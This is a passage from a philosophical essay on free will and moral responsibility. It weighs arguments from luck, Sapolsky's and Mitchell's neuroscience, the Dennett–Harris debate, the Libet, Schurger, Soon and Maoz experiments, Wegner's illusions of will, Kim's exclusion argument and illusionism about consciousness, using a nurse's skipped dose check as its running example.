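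In ordinary life people accept partial control of this kind. A ward manager who wants to know whether the nurse could have read the chart does not ask whether she designed her own character. A sceptic can agree, but reply that our ordinary practices may be unfair. Whether the sceptic is right depends largely on what the responsibility is supposed to justify. If the manager wants an explanation and a promise to do better, it hardly matters where the nurse's impatience came from. But if the imaginary judge punishes her after death, when the punishment can do no one any good, it is much harder to see why she should suffer for a character she did not ultimately choose. Step 2 is therefore fairly plausible for basic desert and implausible for answerability.

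### Why chance may not help

Adding a little indeterminism to escape determinism creates another problem for free will. If exactly the same past could lead the nurse either to check or not to check, nothing about her beforehand settles which she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an undetermined choice to the spin of a roulette wheel in the brain.

Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, illustrates the problem by imagining a woman called Alice, who is torn between lying and telling the truth, and tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state just before her decision and lets it run again. In the passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, Alice tells the truth in 493 of 1,001 replays and lies in the other 508. Anyone watching would conclude that the next replay was "a matter of chance". If so, the original decision was also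 a matter of chance, and van Inwagen concludes that free will is a mystery.

Shabo makes a related argument in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*. If a device openly randomised what someone did, no one would call the result an exercise of free will. Shabo argues that libertarians cannot plausibly say how an undetermined choice is different.

Replays may be a poor test of free will. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, considers what we might see after a very large number of them. The proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth might settle somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, such as at 30 per cent, which would look like chance. If she told the truth every time, her choice would look determined. It is hard to think of a result that would look like free will to an outside observer. That may be because free will is impossible, or because a tally of outcomes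 leaves out why Alice acted each time.

The American philosopher Robert Kane replies that a person's reasons cause her choice, but only with some probability. The nurse's concern for her patient gives her some chance of checking the dose, and her wish to go home gives her some chance of leaving. Whichever she does, she does it for a reason of her own, unlike a roulette wheel. Fischer adds that, on Kane's account, the indeterminism arises because chaotic processes in the brain magnify tiny quantum events until they affect a choice.

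This is a good answer to the charge that an undetermined choice must be senseless, but a less convincing answer to the charge of luck. The nurse's reasons explain why she left, and would equally have explained why she stayed, but nothing explains why she left *rather than* stayed. Derk Pereboom and other sceptics say that in such a theory the agent disappears at the crucial moment, because she does not settle which way the decision goes. Kane's reply does not stop Strawson's regress either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the nurse's reasons have earlier causes, and she did not create those causes even if they are probabilistic.

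Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, defends a more limited kind of libertarian freedom. He considers *torn decisions*, in which a person has two options that seem equally good and picks one while still undecided. In his example, he is torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, and each has a probability of one half until the moment he chooses chocolate. An opponent will say that quantum events in his brain settled the matter, so he didn't. Balaguer replies that those events were *parts* of his decision, not earlier causes of it, just as the collisions of particles are parts of a baseball's hitting a window. He concludes that his conscious decision settled what happened and that nothing made him choose chocolate.

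Balaguer doesn't claim that anyone's decisions are like this, because he thinks there is no good evidence either way. Even if some are, that would do little to support moral responsibility. People who feel certain about what to do commit many serious wrongs, but they aren't making torn decisions, so Balaguer doesn't attribute this freedom to them. When a decision is evenly balanced, it is hard to see why someone who happened to choose badly deserves to suffer more than someone in exactly the same state who happened to choose well.

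Other libertarians say that the person, and not any event in her, causes her choice. If Joe throws a rock through a window, his choice to throw it has no cause except Joe. This would make him the source of the act, but many philosophers doubt that a person, as opposed to some event in a person, can be a cause. According to Dennett, Roderick Chisholm, who defended the view, admitted that every free choice would be a little miracle, so the view will not appeal to a humanist who rejects the supernatural.

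### Sapolsky and Mitchell

While most philosophers who deny free will rely on arguments like these, Sapolsky relies on biology. In *Determined* he traces an act back through its causes, including the person's hormone levels that morning, past traumas, childhood, time in the womb, genes, and whether her ancestors were farmers or herders. He says that no single science disproves free will, but that when all their results are combined, "there's no room for free will".

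Sapolsky's best example is a university graduation where a man is emptying the bins at the edge of the crowd. Sapolsky says that the man and a graduate would swap places if they swapped every factor that neither of them controlled, including their genes, the conditions in the womb and their childhoods. Her childhood had piano lessons and family game nights, while his past had threats of hunger or deportation. This should make anyone more modest about success. The argument does not depend on strict determinism, because if the swap changed their places in nine cases out of ten, the graduate would still owe most of her position to luck. The example shows that she did not give herself the ability to think and make decisions, but not that she lacks it.

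Sapolsky also argues that people have already given up blame in some cases. They once blamed people who had epilepsy or schizophrenia, but stopped when scientists found the causes. He expects the same to happen with the rest of human behaviour. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation, and I think the objection is good in substance. A seizure excuses someone because it bypasses her reasoning, not merely because it has a cause.

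A more basic problem is that Sapolsky never argues against compatibilism. He takes free will to require a break in the chain of causes, shows that there is no such break, and concludes that there is no free will. Fischer objects that this rules out compatibilism by definition. Balaguer calls the ability to make decisions that no earlier event has influenced "Sapolsky-freedom". He agrees that nobody has it, but adds that no serious thinker ever thought otherwise. People say things like "my mother influenced my decision, but I made it of my own free will" without contradicting themselves.

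Balaguer also disputes Sapolsky's claim that quantum randomness, if it exists, averages out long before it could affect anything as large as a brain cell. When physicists measure a quantum event, their instruments register the result on a visible scale, so if the event was undetermined, the reading was too. This shows that randomness does not always average out, but it does not show that randomness affects decisions.

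Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Free Agents*, also published in 2023. In a passage that Fischer quotes, Mitchell calls free will "an evolved biological function" that depends on many parts of the brain working properly. He uses the term to mean the capacity for conscious, rational control of what we do. He thinks science has not undermined the idea that we have this capacity, and he sees no reason to stop holding people responsible.

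On Mitchell's account, free will is something that a brain injury can damage and that a healthy adult has more of than an infant. Sapolsky denies something quite different, since a person could have Mitchell's rational control even if no neuron acted independently of its biological past. Their real disagreement is about whether a person is truly in control if her history produced her self-control. More facts about neurons are unlikely to settle that. Mitchell's biological account also does not answer Strawson's argument, because nobody chooses the brain that evolution and upbringing provide.

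Rome (2025), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, reviews the two books together for the Freethinker, a secularist magazine. He writes that right-thinking people often assume science requires them to deny free will, even though they must act as if they had it. To him, the opposite conclusions that two respected neuroscientists draw from the latest evidence suggest that the issue is far from settled. He thinks Sapolsky refutes many of the weaker claims made for free will, but that the book's wit makes it easy to miss the weaknesses in Sapolsky's own claims. Sapolsky draws only a modest conclusion from the well-known brain experiments on the timing of decisions, which the next section examines.

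### Dennett and Harris

Dennett posted his review of Harris's book online in January 2014, and Harris replied the following month. Both men reject libertarian free will, think that people can reason and change, and distinguish a normal adult from someone who cannot control himself. Dennett calls Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name".

Dennett objects that Harris attacks a confused popular idea of free will and ignores the better versions that philosophers have developed. When people learned that the sun does not go round the earth, they corrected their idea of the sun rather than concluding that it did not exist. Dennett thinks they should do the same with free will. He also doubts that the popular idea is as confused as Harris supposes, citing a 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which between 60 and 80 per cent of participants gave answers that fit compatibilism.

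Harris answers that free will is like the false belief that the sun circles the earth, not like the sun itself. Thoughts, intentions and efforts are like the sun, and he accepts that they exist. He compares compatibilists to a philosopher who reassures believers in Atlantis that the lost city is real because it is the island of Sicily. Sicily may have much of what people wanted from Atlantis, but it did not sink beneath the sea, so Harris says the philosopher and the compatibilists have both changed the subject. He suspects that the survey's participants did not understand what determinism implies.

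They also disagree about what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise. The philosopher J. L. Austin once missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. Dennett thinks this was a mistake. To find out whether a golfer can hole short putts, you watch him attempt many of them in slightly different conditions. Replaying the identical moment wouldn't show whether he has that ability. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour can go at 80, but not with the accelerator in the same position.

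Harris accepts all this as an account of golfing ability, but he says Austin could not have holed *that* putt, or tried harder, with his brain in the state it was in. It makes sense to tell Austin to try harder next time, because that may work, but Harris thinks it makes no sense to blame him in any deeper way. He takes the same view of a murderer. We may have to lock the murderer up, but hating him is irrational once we understand how he came to be what he is.

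Dennett and Harris disagree partly about what "free will" means. Both could say that the nurse had the general ability to check the dose, that she failed to use it, and that with everything exactly as it was she was going to fail. Dennett calls that general ability free will, and Harris does not. But they also disagree about whether she deserves blame for any reason other than the good it may do, which is a moral question that no definition will settle. Dennett says that his toned-down responsibility justifies praise and blame, reward and punishment. Harris says that holding people responsible makes sense only for the sake of its effects. Dennett's examples of golfers and cars show that the nurse had an ability, but he needs a further argument to show that she deserves to suffer for not using it.

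### What philosophers believe

In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed philosophers on free will and other questions. Dennett reports that just over 59 per cent favoured compatibilism, 13 per cent libertarianism and 12 per cent hard determinism. He concludes that almost nine out of ten philosophers reject the view that Harris and many other scientists hold. This is slightly exaggerated, because the three figures add up to only about 84 per cent, and the rest may have been undecided or held another view.

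The figures are a useful corrective to the view that educated people have to choose between science and free will, although a majority can be wrong and philosophers have their own fashions. The figures are less informative about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can believe that free will is compatible with determinism and that we have it, and still hold for other reasons that no one is ever morally responsible.

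## Whether conscious choices cause what we do

A determinist can accept that the nurse skipped the dose check because she decided to leave early, since a decision that has causes can also have effects. *Epiphenomenalism* is the more radical view that the brain causes conscious mental states but those states cause nothing. On this view, the nurse's conscious decision had no effect on what she did. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine produces but which does not help move the train.

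Epiphenomenalism would trouble even a humanist who does not rely on libertarian free will. If it is true, the nurse's conscious thoughts about her patient could not have affected what she did. Some scientists argue for a similar view, citing experiments in which brain activity seems to determine a choice before the person is aware of choosing. Philosophers also have an argument that does not depend on experiments.

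### Libet's experiment

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow negative shift in voltage, called the *readiness potential*, appears on the scalp a second or more before people make a movement at a time they choose. Benjamin Libet, a neuroscientist in San Francisco, wanted to know whether the conscious intention to move starts as early. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues studied six students, though one student's recordings were mostly unusable.

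Each student watched a spot of light circle a small round screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. The student waited for one full revolution and then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions the experimenters also asked the students to let the urge to move appear on its own, without planning. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

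A single readiness potential is too faint to pick out from the brain's other electrical activity. The experimenters therefore lined up 40 recordings at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. These were the average times, with a minus sign for milliseconds before muscle activity:

| Event | Average time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series where students reported some planning | −1,025 |
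| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | −535 |
| Readiness potential begins, in five other series without planning | −270 |
| Student reports wanting to move | −204 |
| Student reports actually moving | −86 |

In most of the unplanned series, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "evidently 'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate" the movement before the person is aware of any decision. The qualification "at the least" matters because a person can prepare to move without having decided to move.

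The clock is an obvious weakness because nobody can check when another person became aware of an urge. The experimenters tested the method with faint pulses to the skin at unpredictable times, which the students placed about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for that error moves the intention closer to the movement and widens the gap between the readiness potential and the intention. The students also reported moving before their muscles were active. They may have been noticing the brain's command to the muscle, as the experimenters suggest, or people may simply be poor at timing mental events. An error as large as the one in reporting movement could not close a gap of 350 milliseconds. It could nearly account for the gap in the five series with the latest readiness potentials, which was 87 milliseconds on one measure, though 334 on another.

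Libet thought conscious control was still possible. The intention came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, which he thought left time for a conscious veto, and the students said they had sometimes felt an urge and cancelled it. He and his co-authors extrapolated only to other spontaneous acts, and wrote that their evidence did not rule out conscious control of acts that follow deliberation.

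A veto may have unconscious beginnings too. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose between pressing a key quickly and holding back for a moment, and report that earlier brain activity predicted the decision to hold back. This counts against the idea that a veto is free of prior causes. Compatibilists can accept that result, because they need the veto to depend on what the person notices and cares about, as when a nurse suddenly remembers the patient's age, stops and goes back to the chart.

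### How noise can look like a decision

Libet assumed that when the readiness potential begins, something specific has begun, such as a decision or at least preparation for one. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation. Activity in the brain's movement areas rises and falls all the time, whether or not anyone is about to move. Someone who has agreed to move at some point soon keeps that activity fairly close to the level that triggers a movement, and eventually a random rise takes it over that level.

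Their model uses an equation that psychologists had already applied to other decisions:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

- *x* is the current level of activity, and Δ*x* is how much it changes in one small step.
- Δ*t* is the length of the step, which they set at 0.001, or a thousandth of a second.
- *I* is a constant push towards moving. It represents the mild urgency of knowing that the experimenter expects a movement before long.
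- *k* is the leak, the rate at which activity drains away. The higher *x* is, the more drains away.
- ξ is random noise, a new number at each step from a bell curve centred on zero.
- *c* sets the size of the noise, here 0.1. The square root appears because random steps partly cancel out, so their total spreads more slowly than time passes.

A movement begins when *x* reaches a threshold, β. The values that best matched how long people waited before moving were *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and β = 0.298. Without noise, *x* would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the person would never move. Noise raises *x* by the remaining 0.078, and nobody chooses when that happens.

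A river that sometimes floods can illustrate why this would produce a slow rise that starts long before the movement. The river's level on any day is close to its level the day before, because water takes time to drain. If a researcher averages the records of the week before each flood, the average will climb steadily towards the flood, even though nothing began to prepare for a flood a week earlier. The river often rose just as much and then fell again, but those weeks are not in the average, because the researcher chose only weeks that ended in a flood.

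The same thing happens in the model. Suppose activity has long since settled around 0.22 and happens to be at 0.298 now. Its average level *t* seconds earlier was then 0.22 + 0.078*e*^(−0.5*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. That gives 0.231 four seconds earlier, 0.249 two seconds earlier and 0.267 one second earlier. The curve rises slowly and then faster, much as a readiness potential does once you turn it upside down. (This simple formula ignores the fact that a movement happens at the *first* crossing, which makes the last part of the climb steeper.)

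Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and fitted the model to the waiting times alone. Without further adjustment, the model also matched the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the button press, accounting for 96 per cent of its variation. This is better evidence for the model than a match obtained by fitting it to the brain recordings.

They also tested the prediction that, if activity drifts up and down throughout the wait, people who have to move suddenly should react faster when it happens to be near the threshold. They played a click at random times and told people to press the button as soon as they heard it. Compared with the slowest third of reactions, the fastest third followed a negative drift in voltage that began before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click, because it was unpredictable. Nor did the fast reactions come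 later in the trial, as they would have if readiness had simply built up during the wait.

Libet had considered a theory of this kind in 1983. He replied that some consistent change in the random process would still have to begin when the readiness potential did, so the act would still start unconsciously. This is wrong because the average can begin to climb without any change in how the random process behaves, as in the river example.

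If crossing the threshold is the decision to move, that decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the button press. The people in Schurger's experiment reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, so the brain's decision and the conscious one would no longer be far apart. But this does not show that the urge causes the movement, and the model doesn't include the urge. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene also write that they have shown only what the readiness potential *could* be. Schurger later gave the model more realistic noise, in which the noise at each moment resembles the noise just before it, in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018).

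Calling the noise in the model "random" doesn't give libertarians much support either, because the noise may have deterministic causes. Roskies, in *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility*, points out that neuroscientists describe many events in brain cells as matters of chance, but cannot tell whether the chance is real or comes from deterministic processes too complicated to follow.

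In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of preparation that the model might miss. People waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could choose to skip the wait, and in others they skipped when told to. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the variation fell more when people chose the moment themselves, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The model could reproduce this pattern, but only if the noise shrinks before a person acts, and the model does not explain why it should.

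In 2025, *Probing for intentions* still described the nature of the readiness potential as contested. Its main conclusion is that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This rules out an easy defence of conscious choice, that people are dimly aware of their intention from the start and merely report it late. But the result fits both Libet's theory and Schurger's, since people need not notice either unconscious preparation or random drift.

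### Predicting which button

Libet's students chose only when to move. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people also chose which hand to use. Each person lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and watched a screen that showed a new letter every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. In almost nine cases out of ten, they reported deciding in the last second before the press.

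The researchers trained a computer program to guess which button a person would press from patterns of brain activity. A region at the very front of the brain carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the person reported deciding. Because blood flow lags behind brain cell activity, the researchers put the true lead at up to ten seconds. No plausible error in reading a clock could explain a lead that long, so this result answers doubts about timing better than Libet's does.

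Soon and colleagues plot accuracies of only 50 to 60 per cent for the brain regions that allowed the earliest predictions, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A slight leaning towards one button, or a habit of not pressing the same button too often, could produce that result. If the leaning had already settled the choice, the program should have predicted it far more accurately, unless the scanner was missing most of the relevant activity.

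Scanner images are coarse, so a better scanner might yet predict such choices well. The team said in a press release on the German science news service idw that the study does not definitively rule out free will, and that they still needed to find out whether a person can reverse a decision that these brain areas have prepared.

### Choices that matter

Nobody has a reason to press the left button rather than the right one in Soon's experiment, or to flick a wrist now rather than in two seconds. The experimenters chose such tasks because they wanted to study choices that nothing outside the person controlled. But people hold one another responsible mainly for choices where there were reasons on both sides.

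Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices that matter with arbitrary ones. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks of trials, the person pressed a key to decide which charity would get a $1,000 donation. In the others, each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed, so the choice was arbitrary. The screens and key presses were the same in both kinds of block.

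People took the donation choices seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on each, compared with one second on each arbitrary choice, and took longer when they liked the two charities about equally. They had rated all the charities beforehand, and 91 per cent of their donation choices agreed with those ratings, compared with 52 per cent of their arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

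A clear readiness potential preceded arbitrary choices but not donation choices. Analyzed individually, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant slope in the last second before arbitrary choices, but only five did before donation choices. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's quickest donation choices with their slowest arbitrary ones, so the extra thinking time probably does not explain it. Their first test could not distinguish between a missing potential and a very small one before donation choices, but a second test, with a different baseline, gave moderate support for its being missing.

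Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with an extended version of Schurger's model. In one part of the brain, activity for each option builds up at a rate that depends on how much the person values it. In another, the activity comes mostly from noise. For an easy donation choice, the push towards the preferred charity was 0.23 and the push towards the other was 0.06. For an easy arbitrary choice, the two were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, so which option reached the threshold first depended largely on chance.

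The experiment shows that Libet's signal is not a general sign of decision-making. It does not show that *conscious* thought determined the donations, because the researchers compared brain signals, not when people became aware of choosing. The build-up of value could also be unconscious. The researchers also go too far in saying that people can be morally responsible only for deliberate decisions. We blame a driver who glances at her phone without deliberating, partly because she didn't deliberate.

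In their data, when people clearly preferred one of the charities, 99 per cent of their donation choices matched their earlier ratings. Someone who had read the ratings could have predicted these choices almost perfectly, and much more than ten seconds ahead. Few people would find that threatening, because the prediction relies on what the donors care about.

### When the feeling and the act come apart

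The psychologist Daniel Wegner attacked conscious will with a different argument. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Wheatley argue that the feeling of willing an act comes from inference rather than observation. Suppose you look at a tree on a windless day and think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley say we are in the same position with our own arms and legs. We have a thought about an action, the action follows, and we conclude that the thought caused it.

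They think we conclude that a thought caused an act when the thought comes shortly before the act, matches it, and no other cause is apparent. When one of these conditions is missing, people can act without feeling that they are doing so. At Victorian séances, sitters rested their hands on a table, felt it turn, and sincerely denied pushing it. Michael Faraday measured the forces and found that they were pushing it. Patients with alien hand syndrome see one of their hands grasp objects or unbutton clothes without feeling that they willed it.

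In studies by Wegner and Valerie Fuller, students placed their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top of theirs, and tried to sense that person's unconscious movements in reply to easy questions. The other person worked for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students still gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time, and credited the other person with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers. They were using their own knowledge without recognising it.

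People also make the reverse error, feeling that they intended something another person did. In Wegner and Wheatley's main experiment, a student and a secret accomplice moved a cursor together over a picture of small objects, and the student rated how much they had intended each stop. The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones, and on some trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the swan. When students heard the word just before a forced stop, they tended to feel that they had intended the stop.

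These cases show that the feeling of willing does not reliably indicate what caused an act. Wegner often wrote as though they also showed that conscious thoughts do not cause acts and that conscious will is an illusion, but that does not follow. An inference that goes wrong in unusual conditions can still be right in ordinary ones. People infer how far away things are from cues that an artist can imitate, yet most things are roughly as far away as they look. Most of the illusions of will also depend on careful arrangements, such as an accomplice or a table with several people's hands on it.

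Wegner and Wheatley call the match between the feeling of conscious will and the real mechanism an essential problem in its own right. Their results also suggest that thoughts have effects, because hearing a word changed what people later said about their intentions. Nahmias (2002) argues that Wegner overstates his thesis. He also argues that Wegner can't consistently reassure readers that conscious will keeps an important place in their lives, because his theory, if true, would threaten their idea of themselves as free and responsible.

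The findings still challenge the view that people always know why they acted. The nurse may sincerely believe that she left because she was exhausted, when she actually wanted to avoid a colleague. But her mistake about the cause would not show that her wants played no part in her leaving.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose further research clears conscious choice of every charge so far. The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that there would still be a problem, because physical causes seem to leave mental ones nothing to do. Call the nurse's decision to leave M, the state of her brain that underlies it P, and her walking away B. In outline, Kim's *exclusion argument* runs as follows:

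1. **Dependence.** M occurs because P does. There could be no difference in her decision without some physical difference.
2. **Distinctness.** M is not the same thing as P. The same decision could have rested on a slightly different brain state.
3. **Closure.** If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. B is a physical event, and P is enough to bring it about.
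4. **Exclusion.** An event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless it has two independent causes, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment.
5. **No coincidence.** The nurse's decision and her brain state are not like two gunmen, and it would be absurd to suppose that every human action involves a coincidence of that kind.
6. Therefore M did not cause B.

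This argument does not depend on determinism. Even if P only made B likely, Kim could say that P was B's only cause. The argument also applies to any mental state that differs from the brain state beneath it, not just to conscious ones.

A dualist can reject closure and say that an immaterial mind acts on the brain, but a humanist who rejects the supernatural will not want to. A more attractive reply is to reject distinctness. If the nurse's decision to leave *is* a brain process, then there is only one cause, and the decision caused the nurse to walk away. Kim used the argument to press philosophers towards this kind of reduction. He thought it could work for beliefs and intentions, but doubted that it could work for the felt quality of experience.

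Christian List rejects reduction for agency, and Malik's view that natural science is not enough to explain people seems to rule it out too. Both therefore have to dispute the exclusion premise. One reason to doubt the premise is that it may also imply that heart attacks and bank failures cause nothing, since they too depend on particles without obviously being identical to any particular arrangement of them. Kim denied that his argument extends this far, but many of his critics think it does.

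### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon called Sophie who has been trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a target that is scarlet, a shade of red, and pecks at it. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet?

By Kim's reasoning, she pecked because the target was scarlet. Its being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so its being red added nothing. But this seems wrong, because she would also have pecked at a crimson target, but not at a blue one. She pecked because the target was red, whatever its exact shade.

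List and the philosopher Peter Menzies turned this idea into a test. One thing makes the difference to another if two statements are true:

- If the first were present, the second would be present too.
- If the first were absent, the second would be absent too.

The target's being red passes both parts of the test. Its being scarlet fails the second part, because if the target hadn't been scarlet, it might easily have been another shade of red, and Sophie would still have pecked.

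The nurse's decision passes this test, because if she had not decided to leave, she would have stayed and read the chart. Her exact brain state probably fails it, because if one cell had fired a moment later, she would very likely still have decided to leave and walked out. On this account, her decision made the difference, and the exact state of her brain is a detail, like the shade of red.

If the trainers had taught Sophie to peck only at scarlet, then scarlet would be the cause instead. So whether decisions cause actions depends partly on how brains work, and experiments can provide evidence about that. In Schurger's model, slightly different noise would have made the person press the button a second earlier or later, so noise makes the difference to when she presses. But she would not have pressed at all if she had not agreed to take part, so her intention to do the task makes the difference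 to whether she presses. Libet asked his students about a passing urge, but the choice that best explains why their wrists moved was their earlier decision to take part.

Kim's defenders can reply that this test is about something other than causation. They will say that a cause has to *produce* its effect, and that the cells of the nurse's brain produced the movement of her legs, whatever would have happened in some other situation. It is hard to refute someone who insists on this meaning. However, when the hospital asks what caused the mistake, it wants to know what would have prevented it, and it would learn that from "she decided not to look" but not from a list of the cells that fired.

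A more serious limitation is that the test supports the claim that intentions affect what we do without showing that it matters whether they are *conscious*. If the nurse would still have left after reaching the same decision without being aware of it, her awareness made no difference to her leaving, even though her decision did. An epiphenomenalist about felt experience can therefore accept everything in the story about the pigeon. To answer him, someone would have to compare what people do with and without awareness of the same information. Whether responsibility requires awareness at all is a separate question.

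### List's conditions for free will

List uses this account of causation in a wider defence of free will. He says that a person has free will if she meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** She has goals and beliefs, and acts on them.
- **Alternative possibilities.** She faces a choice between at least two courses of action, each of which is possible for her.
- **Causal control.** Her intentions cause her actions, and her actions are not merely the effects of brain processes that she does not intend.

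The pigeon argument is meant to show that we have causal control over our actions. Intentional agency is also fairly secure, as long as psychologists continue to explain behaviour by what people want and believe. The condition that we have alternatives is harder to meet, because determinism seems to leave only one possible future.

List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A psychologist might describe the nurse as tired, conscientious on most days, aware of the rule and keen to get home. Many arrangements of her brain cells fit that description, and some lead to her reading the chart while others lead to her leaving. So both actions are possible given everything true of her *as an agent*, even if her exact physical state leads to only one.

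Van Inwagen would object that the nurse was in one particular physical state and had no say over which. Saying that both futures fit a rough description of her may seem no better than saying that a sealed letter might contain a yes or a no, when someone has already written it. List answers that choices exist only at the level of psychology, so the psychological description is not a rough guess at the physical one. Whether this is convincing depends on whether two futures can be possible for a person when only one is possible for the matter she is made of. The account of causation does not depend on this, so a compatibilist who does not think that responsibility requires alternatives can accept the argument about the pigeon without accepting the rest.

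### What would threaten responsibility for deliberate acts

If decisions happen in the brain, we should expect some brain activity to come before them, since thinking takes time, so that activity does not by itself threaten moral responsibility. Roskies draws on Eddy Nahmias's suggestion that people deny responsibility because they think the causes of behaviour *bypass* conscious mental life. On this view, whether a person's thoughts affect what she does matters much more than whether determinism is true.

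To show that the nurse was not responsible for skipping the check, a neuroscientist would therefore have to study acts like hers, in which someone understands what is at stake, rather than flicks of the wrist. The early brain activity would have to determine what she did, so that predictions from it were right nearly every time. It would also have to come before she had considered the reasons for and against skipping the check. If it reflected her weighing of those reasons, the neuroscientist would only be observing her deliberation.

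Even that would not be enough, since an early prediction can be accurate merely because nothing new happened in the meantime. The decisive test would be to change her reasons after the prediction. Suppose the scanner predicts that the nurse will leave, and at that moment a colleague mentions that the patient is a small child. If she turns back to the chart, her thinking made a difference. If she walks out regardless, and says afterwards that she carefully took the child into account, her account of herself is badly wrong. One such case might only show that she was callous or in a hurry. The threat would be a finding that no reason, however strong, ever changed what people did once the early activity had begun, even when they had ample time to think.

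None of the experiments by Libet, Soon or Wegner comes close to showing that conscious choice is bypassed in deliberate acts. The students in Libet's experiment could cancel an urge, and people in Maoz's experiment gave their money to the charities they preferred. A study could still find that conscious choice is bypassed in particular circumstances, perhaps in a panic or at the end of a double shift. We would then have a reason to excuse what people do in those circumstances, as we already excuse what someone does during a seizure, but not to excuse a nurse who had time to think and wanted to get home.

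## What responsibility would lose if consciousness were an illusion

Some philosophers go further than the epiphenomenalists and say that felt experience only seems to exist. If they are right, moral responsibility might be threatened in two ways. First, perhaps nobody can blame the nurse for skipping the dose check unless she was conscious of what she was doing. Second, the patient's suffering is a large part of the reason she should have made the check, and without felt experience there might be no suffering.

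### Three claims about the mind

*Phenomenal consciousness* is the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. *Illusionism about consciousness* is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and only seems to because of how the brain represents its own states. Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett are its best-known defenders. Illusionism about free will is a separate view, held by Saul Smilansky, that belief in libertarian free will is false but socially valuable.

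The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland defend *eliminative materialism*, the view that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs and desires. They call such talk "folk psychology" and regard it as a crude theory of behaviour. Malik, writing in New Humanist, jokes that they cannot believe their own theory, a charge discussed in the next section.

| View | Felt pain | Beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|
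| Epiphenomenalism about felt experience | Exists, but causes nothing | Exist, and may cause actions |
| Illusionism about consciousness | Does not exist, but seems to | Exist, and may cause actions |
| Eliminative materialism | Not what the view is about | Do not exist |

A person can hold one of these views without the others. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) avoids the word "eliminativism" partly because it suggests that he rejects folk psychology as a whole. Most illusionists have to accept that something very like beliefs exists, since an illusion requires someone to get something wrong.

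Illusionists also use epiphenomenalism to argue for their own view. If felt qualities are not physical, Kim's exclusion argument implies that they have no effect on what people do, including what they say about those qualities. When the patient says "It's agony", the agony would then have no part in producing the words. Frankish thinks it is simpler to conclude that no such quality existed, and to look for whatever did produce the words.

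### How the illusion is supposed to work

Frankish compares felt experience to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who sees a convincing demonstration could conclude that physics needs a new force, accept the power as real and try to explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Most philosophers of consciousness respond to felt experience in one of the first two ways, while illusionists take the third.

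The patient's pain begins when the wrong dose damages tissue and signals from the damage set off a very large reaction. The reaction seizes his attention, tenses his muscles, changes his breathing, frightens him and makes him want it to stop. His brain also tracks this reaction, but tracking every detail would be useless, so it produces a simplified summary. The summary represents thousands of separate changes as one simple thing, an awful quality that he seems to know directly. According to illusionists, the reaction is real but the simple quality is not.

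Dennett compares consciousness to a computer screen. A user can control the machine well by dragging a picture of a document into a picture of a folder, even though there are no little folders inside the machine. Dennett acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a screen needs a user and nobody inside the brain is watching a display. Frankish says that once the brain has produced its summary, many separate systems react to it, and being impressed by the illusion consists only of those reactions.

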